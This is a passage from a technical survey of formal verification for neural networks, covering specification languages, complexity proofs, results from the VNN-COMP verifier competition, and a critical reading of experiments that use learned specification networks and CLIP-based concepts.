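Roy and colleagues acknowledge one gap in the formal semantics. The meaning of a query depends on what the ONNX file computes, but ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group has been preparing one for part of the format since 2024 but had announced no release date. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to a "network theory", a list of what any model format has to supply, namely its number types, arrays, networks and the function that each network computes. The rest of the definition is exact, so a precise account of an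 ONNX version would determine the meaning of every query over that version.

They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks definitions and proofs written by people). Agda confirms that the syntax, types and semantics fit together, and researchers can build on the Agda code to prove solvers or translators correct. This does not show that any existing solver follows the standard. Solvers need not support every feature. A solver can declare that it accepts only queries about a single network, in which case it would reject the stop-sign query.

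### Auxiliary networks that nobody trains

Individual fairness compares two runs of the same network, so no single run can violate it. Computer scientists call such a requirement a hyperproperty. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) expresses hyperproperties with two auxiliary networks. An input network turns a list of numbers, each within fixed limits, into the inputs to be compared. The network under verification runs once on each input. A satisfaction network then receives all the inputs and outputs and computes a number that is at least 0 exactly when the requirement holds.

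Engineers construct these auxiliary networks by hand, without training, to match the requirement exactly. This is possible because ReLUs can compute maxima, minima and absolute values without error. By contrast, the accuracy of a NeSAL specification network, such as the stop-sign detector, depends on how well it was trained.

Suppose a bank's network computes a risk score from income and debt, and the score must not rise when income rises. The input network takes two incomes a and b and one debt d, and outputs two applicants, (min(a, b), d) and (max(a, b), d). The satisfaction network subtracts the second applicant's score from the first's. If the network under verification computes d minus income, the satisfaction network outputs max(a, b) − min(a, b), which is never negative, so the requirement holds.

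In Boetius and Leue's version of this example, the input network orders the two values of the chosen feature but mistakenly lets all other features differ between the inputs. It would compare an applicant with income 2 and no debt, whose score is −2, with an applicant with income 3 and debt 5, whose score is 2. The score has risen, so the scoring network fails the check, although it never raises the score for higher income alone. Read literally, their formula requires the score to ignore every feature except income. Building an auxiliary network exactly, instead of training it, rules out training errors, but the engineer can still encode the wrong requirement.

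Boetius and Leue adopt a more useful definition of global robustness. Requiring a constant label under every small change would rule out any useful classifier, so the definition adds an extra class, "not robust here". Two neighbouring inputs must receive the same label unless at least one of them falls in the extra class. The classifier can then separate cats from dogs with a strip of "not robust here" inputs that is too wide for one small change to cross. The definition also allows fragile behaviour on pictures of pure noise, as long as the network assigns them to the extra class.

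To check a hyperproperty, Boetius and Leue join the input network, the copies of the network under verification and the satisfaction network into one large network. A requirement that compares all five values of a sensitive attribute together needs five copies. They prove, directly from the definitions, that the hyperproperty holds exactly when the large network's output is never negative. A verifier without built-in support for hyperproperties can therefore check them if it accepts networks with branching structure, and they name α,β-CROWN as one that already did. They ran no experiments. VNN-LIB 2.0 was designed to make this kind of merging unnecessary.

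NeSAL can also state these requirements, by evaluating f several times and writing the comparison as a formula. The reverse is nearly true, because Boetius and Leue's definition only requires the satisfaction network to be a neural network. An engineer could place a trained stop-sign detector inside it, and the result would be the stop-sign claim, apart from the treatment of ties. The two approaches differ less in their mathematics than in what they assume about the second network. Boetius and Leue want that network to be right by construction, which limits them to requirements that somebody can write down.

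### Vehicle: one specification for three kinds of tool

Engineers usually write a machine's requirements in units such as metres and seconds, but a neural network works with rescaled numbers that have no units. *Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) describes an "embedding gap", the lack of a practical way to connect a proof about a network with a proof about the system around it. The paper's language, also called Vehicle, lets engineers write the requirement in ordinary units and translates it for solvers, training software and proof assistants.

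Their example is a car on a straight road 6 units wide. A crosswind pushes the car sideways, changing by at most 1 per unit of time, and a sensor measures the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. A network receives the current and the previous reading and chooses a change in sideways velocity. Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda that the car never leaves the road, provided that the network meets one condition. Whenever both readings lie within 3.25 metres of the centre,

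−1.25 < change + 2 × current reading − previous reading < 1.25.

The network takes readings between −4 and 4 metres, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a reading r enters as x = (r + 4)/8. Vehicle replaces each r with 8x − 4. The limits ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the expression in the middle becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y − 4, where x₀ and x₁ are the rescaled current and previous readings and y is the output. The condition is violated if this expression is at most −1.25 or at least 1.25, so Vehicle sends Marabou two queries. Marabou searches for inputs with 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 in the first and 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25 in the second. The condition holds if neither query has a solution. If Marabou finds a solution, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

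Vehicle can also produce a training objective from the same text, using a logic with numerical truth values to score how far the network is from meeting the condition. Training on this objective makes success more likely but does not guarantee it, so the solver still has to check the result. Vehicle can then export the verified condition to Agda, where it is used to complete the proof about the car. Agda does not read the network's weights. The exported code calls Vehicle to check whether a proof exists, and Vehicle compares a stored hash of the network file with the current file. If somebody has retrained the network since verification, the Agda proof fails.

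Daggitt and colleagues formally defined the meaning of Vehicle's core language and proved in Agda that its translations to solver queries and training objectives are sound. They have not formalised the correctness of the export to Agda, which the proof about the car depends on.

Vehicle's notation includes "for all" and "there exists", but Marabou can't solve every specification written in it. Vehicle therefore rejects specifications that multiply variables by each other or alternate the two quantifiers, and its error message shows where the problem arose. Knowing the location matters because some of Vehicle's example specifications run to more than 300 lines.

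A Vehicle specification can apply several networks to the same variable, so the stop-sign claim would not need a list of pixel equalities. Daggitt and colleagues do not try such a claim, and they consider Vehicle hard to apply to computer vision, which lacks clear criteria for correctness. A specification network could supply a criterion, but that criterion would itself be learned.

### First-order logic and its limits

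Bollig defines a language with unrestricted quantifiers, called neural network logic or NNL. It consists of linear real arithmetic plus statements of the form N(x) = y, meaning that network N maps x to y. "For all" and "there exists" may occur anywhere. NNL can therefore express the bank's claim that NeSAL could not:

for all x: x is rejected → there exists x′: x′ is an affordable change of x and x′ is accepted.

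Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide every NNL sentence about ReLU networks. The algorithm translates the networks into formulas, much as NeSAL does, and then decides the resulting sentence of linear real arithmetic. NeSAL's restriction to "for all" therefore makes claims suitable for existing solvers, but claims would be decidable without it. Bollig does not claim that the algorithm is fast enough for large networks.

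*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024), a paper from database research, compares what two logics can express about a network with one output. Black-box logic is first-order logic over the real numbers with a symbol F for the function the network computes. It can describe robustness, or the smallest change that would turn a rejected loan application into an accepted one, but it cannot refer to neurons. White-box logic, called FO(SUM), treats the network as a weighted graph and resembles SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Its variables range over neurons instead of real numbers, and it can add up weights. An FO(SUM) formula can test whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons, or identify neurons that could be removed with little effect on the output for a given input.

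To compare the two fairly, Grohe and colleagues look at model-agnostic queries, which give the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. NeSAL claims are model-agnostic because they refer only to inputs and outputs, but a VNN-LIB query about a hidden layer generally is not.

Black-box logic provably cannot state that the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero, or in other words that the average output on this interval is zero. The proof uses two finite sets of points between 0 and 1 with no point in common, and a function that is zero except for a narrow upward tooth at each point of one set and an equally large downward tooth at each point of the other. The integral of this function is zero exactly when the two sets have the same number of points. First-order logic can define the function from the sets, so if it could also state that the integral is zero, it could state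 that the sets are equally large, which logicians have long known it cannot do.

The theorem also applies to NeSAL, because a claim about f with fixed ReLU specification networks can be rewritten in black-box logic. Such claims therefore cannot express that f's average output on an interval is zero. Adding quantifiers would not help, since black-box logic already has them. FO(SUM) can express the integral for networks of a known depth, because it can add up the areas under the pieces of the function.

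If the number of layers is unbounded, FO(SUM) can express only the model-agnostic queries that have the same answer for every network. For example, it cannot state that F(0) = 0. A formula has to compute the output layer by layer, and a fixed formula can do this for only a fixed number of layers.

For networks with a fixed number of inputs and layers, however, every yes-or-no question in the linear part of black-box logic has an equivalent in FO(SUM). This is the main theorem of Grohe and colleagues, who summarise it as "SQL can verify neural networks." The result is surprising because black-box logic can refer to all real numbers, while FO(SUM) can refer only to finitely many neurons. It holds because a ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. In the obstacle example, f has one ReLU, ReLU(1.5 − 2x), whose slope changes only at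 x = 0.75, so we can find the largest value of f between 0 and 1 by checking 0, 0.75 and 1. The regions become more complicated with more inputs and layers, but finite combinations of neurons can still represent them.

The theorem is about what the language can express. It gives a separate formula for each number of inputs and layers, so it does not guarantee a quick check for an image with hundreds of pixels.

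*Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed limit on layers by adding recursion. All neurons start without a value. A rule then computes each neuron's value from the neurons that feed into it, and this repeats until nothing changes, so one formula can evaluate networks of any depth. If multiplication is forbidden within recursion, queries can always be evaluated in time polynomial in the network's size. This restricted language can also express every model-agnostic query computable in polynomial time, provided the network's weights are not too large after a simplification step.

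The restricted language probably cannot express all linear black-box queries, because some very simple ones are NP-complete even for networks with a single input. Most computer scientists believe that NP-complete problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. It is still an open question whether the unrestricted recursive language can express all linear black-box queries.

In the following table, "learned concepts" means that a trained network can stand for a term such as "stop sign".

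| Language | Several networks | Quantifiers | Hidden layers | Learned concepts | Formal semantics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeSAL | yes | implicit "for all" | no | yes, its main purpose | yes, on paper |
| VNN-LIB 1.0 | only after merging | implicit "there exists" | no | only after merging | no |
| VNN-LIB 2.0 | yes | implicit "there exists" | yes | possible, as another network | yes, in Agda, relative to the model format |
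| Hyperproperties with auxiliary networks | several runs of one network | implicit "for all" | no | possible, but not intended | yes, on paper |
| Vehicle | yes | both, but no alternation for solvers | no | possible, as another network | yes, in Agda |
| NNL | yes | both, anywhere | no | possible, as another network | yes, on paper |
| Black-box logic | one in the main results | both, over real numbers | no | not studied | yes, on paper |
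| FO(SUM) | one in the main results | both, over neurons only | yes | not studied | yes, on paper |

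## Complexity proofs and verifier competitions: how hard the check is

Bollig's algorithm for NNL also decides every NeSAL claim about ReLU networks whose conditions are linear, but the proof gives no useful bound on the algorithm's running time. Complexity theory describes how running time can grow in the worst case, and the annual competition measures how many claims current tools can decide within seconds or minutes.

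### Deciding a claim by cases

Bollig's proof handles alternating quantifiers by representing real numbers as infinite strings of digits and constructing an automaton from the formula. The automaton is a simple machine that reads these strings and accepts exactly those that represent solutions of the formula.

Checking NeSAL claims requires only the case splits described earlier. Once we fix whether each ReLU in f and g is on (passing its input through) or off (outputting 0), both networks are linear functions, and the conditions that keep the ReLUs in these states are linear inequalities. The negated claim then becomes a system of linear inequalities, or several alternative systems if it contains "or". Linear programming can determine in polynomial time whether each system has a solution. With k ReLUs there are at most 2ᵏ cases, so trying them all eventually gives an answer.

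Checking every case can take a very long time. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, have only 300 ReLUs each, but that allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, which is more than 10⁹⁰. Verifiers try to reduce k by showing in advance that some ReLUs are always on or always off for the inputs in question, so that only the rest need case splits.

### Why finding a violation is NP-complete

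A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short hint that makes it quick to check. For the question "does a violation exist?", the natural hint is a counterexample, and Katz and colleagues used it in their 2017 paper on Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange (2022) point out a gap in this argument in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and the Reluplex paper did not show that a short counterexample exists whenever any counterexample does.

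Sälzer and Lange use a different hint, the on/off state of every ReLU, which takes one bit per neuron. Once these states are fixed, the remaining problem is a linear program. Their argument also fills the gap in the original proof, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial size. It works for any piecewise linear activation function. If the number of ReLUs is bounded by a constant, it gives a polynomial-time algorithm, because the number of cases to try is bounded too.

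NP-completeness also requires that every other problem in NP can be translated into this one. The proof starts from 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

1 − ReLU(b − a − c).

The result is 0 if b is true and a and c are false, and 1 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the query is whether some input makes the sum equal to the number of clauses.

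However, the inputs are real numbers, and setting every variable to 0.5 would satisfy every clause of this kind. The network therefore needs a second output that adds up x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. For x between 0 and 1, this term is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so requiring the second output to be 0 forces every variable to be either false or true. Sälzer and Lange found that the Reluplex paper also contained a mistake in this step, which Katz and colleagues corrected in a later version.

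The same reasoning covers NeSAL. The translated formula F ∧ G has the same form as a formula for a single larger network, and if the negated post-condition contains "or", the hint can specify which alternative to check. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and proving that there is none is coNP-complete. Every false claim has a short counterexample, but no known proof method gives a short proof of every true claim.

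### Very small networks and pairs of networks

Restricting the network rarely makes the problem tractable. Sälzer and Lange state that it remains NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also when the weights and biases are limited to one negative value, zero and one positive value. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that, with one hidden layer and one output, even checking whether the output stays at or below a threshold t is coNP-hard for every t and every input region that is not flat.

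*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification is NP-complete even for networks that take a single number between 0 and 1 and have at most four neurons per layer. Plotting the function can be impractical because depth can make the plot extremely jagged. A layer of two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length, and k such layers in a row produce 2ᵏ straight pieces. The paper also proves that it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose minimum is 0 from networks whose minimum is far above 0, so even a rough estimate of the minimum is hard to compute.

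Comparing two networks is no easier than checking one. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to find an input on which the outputs of two ReLU networks differ by at least ε. The proof starts with a query about one network and uses that network and the query's conditions to build a second, so that the two networks differ by at least ε on some input exactly when the query has a solution. The paper's argument for membership in NP had the same gap as the Reluplex paper's, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) closed it with Sälzer and Lange's method. The 2024 paper also covers top-1 equivalence, which requires only that both networks predict the same class. Finding a violation of this property is also NP-complete, but the proof needs a separate reduction because a violation requires another class to have a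 strictly higher score.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an easy case: an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether two networks with one hidden layer compute exactly the same function. The difference of the two networks is itself a network with one hidden layer. If its bends all cancel, it is a linear function plus a constant, so with n inputs the algorithm only needs to check that it is zero at n + 1 suitably chosen points. With two or more hidden layers, the problem is coNP-complete.

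Even this easy case becomes hard when the two networks only have to agree within a tolerance. Suppose we want to check whether a network with one hidden layer stays at or below 5 on a box of inputs, and simple bounds show that it never falls below −3. It then stays at or below 5 exactly when it is within 4 of a network that always outputs 1. Approximate equivalence on a box is therefore at least as hard as the threshold question, which is coNP-hard. Engineers usually want the approximate version, because two networks trained separately almost never agree exactly.

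### Sigmoid-like activations

A sigmoid neuron computes 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so the translated formula contains exponentials. No one knows whether an algorithm can decide all formulas of real arithmetic with exponentials. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true.

Verifiers can still prove many claims about sigmoid networks by enclosing the curve between straight lines. Splitting is less effective for sigmoids than for ReLUs, because each half of a ReLU is straight, whereas a piece of a sigmoid is still curved. A claim that holds without any margin may therefore remain undecided however often the verifier splits.

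### What a specification network adds

If f has k undecided ReLUs and g has m, the number of cases can reach 2ᵏ⁺ᵐ. Adding a detector of the same size to an ACAS Xu network raises the limit from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. Engineers can keep m low by choosing a small detector, but it may be less accurate.

The range of inputs often matters more. A neuron in the first layer might add up 784 pixels, half of them with weight 0.01 and half with −0.01. If the sum is 0.5 for a particular photograph and each pixel may change by at most 0.01, the sum can change by at most 784 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.08. It stays positive, so the ReLU is always on and the verifier can treat it as linear. If the claim covers all images, with pixels between 0 and 1, the sum ranges from −3.92 to 3.92 and the ReLU could be on or off. These wide ranges also loosen the bounds on later layers.

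The stop-sign claim restricts f only on pictures that g accepts, which should leave fewer inputs to check. But a verifier that computes bounds forwards from the inputs starts with all pictures and determines which ones g accepts only at the end. It benefits from the restriction only if it can carry this information back to the inputs. CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, does this by repeatedly computing a smaller set that still contains every input that could violate the claim.

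### Branch and bound with linear relaxations

The leading tools avoid most of the 2ᵏ cases by replacing each undecided ReLU with straight lines. If the ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

because the graph of the ReLU never rises above the straight line between its end points. From below, the line αz is a valid bound for any α between 0 and 1. This replacement is called a linear relaxation. The tool starts at the output and substitutes these bounds layer by layer until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. On a box of inputs, it can then read off the worst case by setting each input to its upper or lower limit.

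The obstacle example from the discussion of NeSAL shows how the method works with two networks. For x between 0 and 1, f gives braking the score x and driving on the score y₂ = ReLU(1.5 − 2x), while g reports an obstacle if v = ReLU(2x − 1) exceeds 0.5. The relaxation gives the upper bounds v ≤ x and y₂ ≤ 1.5 − 1.5x. A violation needs v > 0.5, which by the first bound requires x > 0.5, and y₂ ≥ x, which by the second requires x ≤ 0.6. The relaxation can't rule out a violation for x above 0.5 and up to 0.6, so the claim is still undecided.

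The verifier now branches on the ReLU in g. If it is off, v is 0 and there is no violation. If it is on, v is exactly 2x − 1, so a violation requires x > 0.75, which contradicts x ≤ 0.6. This proves the claim without splitting the ReLU in f, whereas the exact search described earlier had to split both ReLUs. On large networks, each split avoided by a good bound can eliminate a whole subtree of cases.

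α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs these computations on a graphics processor. It adjusts the slopes α automatically to tighten the bounds, and its β-CROWN component takes account of earlier splits when it computes new ones. It also adds cutting planes, extra linear inequalities that exclude impossible combinations of neuron states. Another way to branch is to split the input region. PyRAT does this for small problems and splits ReLUs in larger ReLU networks. Input splitting works well with five inputs, but halving each of the 3,072 values of a small colour picture just once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

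Bounds alone already settle many claims. SuperSimple, the baseline that never branches, proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu claims that α,β-CROWN proved.

### What verifiers solved in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones. Ladner and colleagues (2026) list 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. Participants chose the regular benchmarks by vote. They contain 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a claim and a time limit.

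α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of these, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant in two months, came second with 92 per cent. PyRAT reached 79 per cent and SuperSimple 46. One easy benchmark, safeNLP, accounts for almost a third of the instances. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share falls to 91 per cent.

The following table gives α,β-CROWN's results on selected benchmarks. The time limits are averages, calculated from each benchmark's total time budget.

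| Benchmark | Claim | Inputs | Parameters | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | sentences similar to a given one stay in its class | 30 | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | safe advice in a region of flight states | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| CIFAR-100 | local robustness | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 | local robustness, from one changed pixel to all | 150,528 | 138 million | 20 min | 18 of 18 |
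| SAT ReLU | encoded 3-SAT formulas | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| cersyve | safety in the whole state space | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 90 s | 12 of 12 |
| cGAN | a generated image shows the requested distance | 5 | 0.5–68 million | 17 min | 20 of 21 |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance but only 38 of 60 in a benchmark of much smaller image classifiers. The benchmark's author had deliberately included claims that the same tool had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds. Tools have become much better at checking ACAS Xu, where the original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

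Four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, even though these networks encode the kind of problem that makes verification NP-hard. This is consistent with NP-completeness, which concerns how the time grows in the worst case. Random formulas with at most 100 variables are still manageable.

The tools did much worse on the traffic sign benchmark, which tests the local robustness of classifiers. These classifiers were trained on the German signs that Xie and colleagues also used, but they restrict most of their numbers to +1 and −1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 claims, and no tool proved any of the remaining nine.

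The organisers counted one wrong answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and none from Vibecheck or PyRAT. Agate had 955, largely because a bug made its counterexamples invalid. These figures are lower limits, since the organisers penalise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 instances as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Nobody found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most images for which one was easy to find, so the absence of a penalty is weak evidence that ACT was right.

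### From local robustness to global claims about two networks

About two thirds of the regular instances concern small changes to a single image or sentence, where tight input ranges fix the state of many ReLUs in advance. Training can also help, and several benchmarks use networks trained to be robust or easier to verify. A global claim about an ordinary network has neither advantage. The Relusplitter benchmark isolates the effect of undecided neurons by rewriting a network so that fewer ReLUs have a fixed state. The network still computes the same function, but the same claim becomes harder to prove.

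Verifiers can sometimes check a property that involves a second trained network. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to check is that the two distances roughly agree, so the second network is effectively a specification network. Some of these pairs have tens of millions of parameters, yet α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the 21 instances. However, only five input values vary, all within small ranges.

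The competition's global claims also involve few inputs or small networks. The cersyve claims cover every state of a control system, but each state has at most six numbers. A new benchmark called "isomorphic ACAS Xu" probably compares pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure and different weights, although the organisers had not yet received a description of it. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, PyRAT solved 40 and Vibecheck solved 38. All three scored perfectly on ordinary ACAS Xu claims, which suggests that comparing networks is harder even at this size.

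These results are a good reason to try verifying a global claim about two small controllers. They are much weaker evidence that the stop-sign claim can be checked, because it combines thousands of free inputs, wide ranges and two image networks. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe has all three. A verifier may still find a counterexample quickly if such a claim is false, but the 94 per cent success rate is a poor guide to whether it could prove a true one.

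## Solver experiments: does the classifier recognise the right class?

Xie and colleagues checked claims that cover all images and involve two image networks, a combination missing from the competition benchmarks, but their networks were very small. They used two standard collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark has 39,209 training and 12,630 test images of 43 types of sign, and the researchers checked claims about the first ten types.

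The experiments tested three properties. Class recognition requires the classifier f to output class c whenever a detector g accepts the image. The confidence property requires f to be confident on typical images, and the equivalence property requires two networks to compute nearly the same function. All networks use ReLUs.

| Property and images | Inputs | Hidden layers of f | Outputs of f | Hidden layers of g | Outputs of g |
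|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class recognition, digits | 784 | 3 of 10 neurons | 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 |
| Class recognition, signs | 256 | 3 of 12 | 43 | 3 of 5 | 2 |
| Confidence, digits | 196 | 1 of 10 | 10 | 1 of 10 | 196 |
| Confidence, signs | 256 | 1 of 10 | 43 | 1 of 10 | 256 |
| Equivalence, digits | 784 | 3 of 20 | 10 | 3 of 20 | 10 |
| Equivalence, signs | 256 | 3 of 35 | 43 | 3 of 35 | 43 |

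To keep the checks manageable, the researchers shrank the traffic signs to 16 by 16 pixels, and the digits to 14 by 14 for the confidence property. The sign networks take 256 inputs, one per pixel, so they don't use colour.

Each dataset has ten class-recognition checks (one per class), 200 confidence checks (one for each combination of two thresholds) and ten equivalence checks (one per tolerance). The researchers repeated everything five times with differently trained networks, for a total of 2,200 checks across the two datasets. They ran their prototype, NSV, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and stopped any check after 1,800 seconds. They wanted to show that an existing solver can handle such claims and return useful counterexamples, and said they were not interested in speed or large networks.

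### The results for class recognition

For a class c, the claim is

{ true } y₁ ← f(x) ∧ y₂ ← g(x) { y₂ = 1 → argmax(y₁) = c }.

The pre-condition "true" allows every list of 784 or 256 numbers, including noise and values that no pixel can have. The claim therefore holds only if f outputs c for every input that g accepts, even a meaningless one.

On the digits, one benchmark timed out and NSV found a counterexample in every other check. The counterexamples are expected, because a single test image of a 2 that g recognises and f misreads refutes the claim, and networks with ten neurons per layer almost always make some mistakes of this kind. An engineer can find such an image by running both networks on the test set. The time-out is more informative, because the two digit networks together have only 60 ReLUs, a fifth of the number in one ACAS Xu network.

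On the traffic signs, NSV proved all 50 claims. These are the only proofs among the 2,200 checks, since NSV refuted every confidence and equivalence claim on both datasets. In the preprint, Xie and colleagues attribute the 50 proofs to the low resolution of the images, but do not explain why this would make f more reliable. In the conference version, they instead believe that the claims were "vacuously true" because the low resolution kept g from detecting the class.

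The revised explanation is much more plausible. A non-vacuous proof would mean that f outputs c on every input that g accepts, including noise. No pair of digit networks is known to do this, so it would be surprising if all 50 pairs of sign networks did. A constant f could explain the result only if training happened to produce an f that always outputs "class 1" for the first claim, one that always outputs "class 2" for the second, and so on.

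But vacuity requires g to reject every possible input, not just blurred signs. A network with five neurons per layer can easily end up like this, because its two outputs are constant if all five neurons in its last hidden layer output 0 whatever the input. Training may even favour a constant "no", since a detector that always answers "no" is right on about 98 per cent of the images if one in 43 shows the class. High accuracy would therefore not rule this out, and Xie and colleagues report no accuracy for any of their networks.

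### One more query

The vacuity check from the obstacle example can settle the matter. The original query is

F ∧ G ∧ y₂ = 1 ∧ argmax(y₁) ≠ c,

and leaving out the two parts that concern f gives

G ∧ y₂ = 1.

If the shorter query has no solution, the proof is vacuous. This query is much easier than the original. For the traffic signs, it involves 15 ReLUs, which allow at most 32,768 cases, whereas the original involves 51 ReLUs and 42 alternative classes. Xie and colleagues do not report running the shorter query, and say only that they believe the proof is vacuous.

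An engineer should also run g on labelled test images. If g accepts any of them, the claim is not vacuous and the solver query is unnecessary. If g accepts none, the solver may still find a noise pattern that g accepts. The claim would then not be logically vacuous, but we would learn nothing from it about how f treats real signs.

If all 50 proofs are vacuous, the evaluation contains no proof that constrains f. The results support the claim that NSV is good at refuting claims about pairs of very small networks, which is narrower than Xie and colleagues' conclusion that NSV is effective at verifying diverse properties.

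### What a counterexample or a proof establishes

Suppose c is the digit 2, and the solver returns an image that g accepts as a 2 and f classifies as a 7. The solver cannot determine which network is right. If a person sees a 2 in the image, f has made a mistake, but if they see a 7, the specification was wrong. The image may also be noise, in which case there is no correct answer and the engineer learns little about how f classifies digits. Xie and colleagues print no counterexamples to class recognition, so we cannot tell which of these cases was common on MNIST.

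A proof would show that f assigns class c to every input that g accepts, including those g accepts wrongly. Suppose c is the digit 2, and g recognises 98 per cent of real 2s but also accepts 1 per cent of other digits. If the claim holds, f recognises at least 98 per cent of real 2s, but it also labels at least 1 per cent of other digits as 2.

This makes the claim an odd requirement for a classifier. If g ever accepts a picture of a 7, a perfect f violates the claim. The stop-sign claim has the same problem, but it matters less there because braking for a red balloon is usually less harmful than failing to brake for a sign.

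### Who specifies the specification?

A sceptic can object that the learned specification, g, needs a specification too. To prove that g recognises stop signs, we would need a formula for "stop sign", and we use g because nobody can write one. A third network could serve as the specification for g, but it would need a specification itself.

One reply is that g needs testing, not proof. By the argument above, a proof carries g's detection rate over to f, so measuring how many signs g misses gives a limit on how many f can miss. One could instead measure f directly on the same pictures, but using g makes sense if it is tested once, at great expense, and then used to check many different networks. This fits Xie and colleagues' suggestion that regulators might supply specification networks. In the conference version they describe g as "trained by an authority", though in the experiments they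 trained it themselves.

Training g independently of f, as the researchers advise, helps with refutation but makes proofs harder to obtain. A proof requires f to repeat all of g's false alarms, and independently trained networks are unlikely to have the same ones. Even separate datasets don't guarantee different mistakes, since both may lack pictures of snow-covered signs. In the digit experiment, f and g have the same hidden layers, and the researchers name only one dataset for both.

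An engineer can use several detectors instead of one, as NeSAL allows. Suppose that each of three detectors misses 5 per cent of stop signs and wrongly accepts 1 per cent of other pictures, and that their mistakes are independent. The figures then depend on how many of the three must accept a picture before the claim applies to it:

| Claim applies when | Signs it misses | Other pictures it includes |
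|---|---|---|
| at least one detector accepts | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| at least two accept | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| all three accept | 14% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of the three detectors to agree improves both figures, but the gain would be smaller in practice because detectors tend to fail on the same difficult pictures. The query would also grow from 60 ReLUs to 120 with three detectors of the size used for the digits.

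Restricting the inputs removes some of the meaningless counterexamples. If the claim covers only small changes to photographs that a person has labelled, the person's label identifies the concept and g is unnecessary, but the claim is then ordinary local robustness. Using an autoencoder to filter out unusual images lets the claim cover more inputs, but it adds a second learned component that somebody has to trust.

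These replies make the assumption that g captures the concept easier to test, or less damaging when it is false, but they don't remove it. I would accept a learned specification for finding faults, where a person can inspect each disagreement. I would be more suspicious of a proof that relies on one, especially if nobody has reported how often g is right.

### Concepts from a vision-language model

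Training a new detector for every concept is laborious, so Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take the concepts from CLIP, a network trained on many captioned pictures. CLIP turns a picture or text into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding, and its training has made the embeddings of matching pictures and captions point in similar directions. The researchers get a direction for "metallic" by averaging the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They treat a picture as containing more of a concept when the angle between its embedding and the concept's direction is smaller.

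Their specification language, Con_spec, compares the strengths of two concepts. A typical claim is

predict(truck) → wheels > ears,

meaning that whenever the classifier outputs "truck", the picture contains wheels more strongly than ears. This runs in the opposite direction to class recognition in NeSAL. It starts from the classifier's answer and asks whether the classifier gave it for a sensible reason.

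The classifier is a ResNet18, a standard image network. It correctly classifies 96.7 per cent of the test images in RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 pictures in ten classes with labels for 18 attributes. A solver could not handle a query containing both the classifier and CLIP's image network. Mangal and colleagues instead use the classifier's own embedding, the 512 numbers it computes just before its last layer. They fit a linear map (plus a constant) that converts this embedding w into an approximation z of CLIP's embedding. The claim then concerns only the map and the last layer, which is linear and has no ReLUs.

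The angles do not spoil this. For concept directions p and q, the condition that p is stronger than q is

(z · p) / (|z| |p|) > (z · q) / (|z| |q|).

Both sides contain the factor 1/|z|, which cancels, and the lengths of p and q are constants, so the remaining inequality is linear in w. The solver therefore needs no case splits, and each check takes at most a few seconds.

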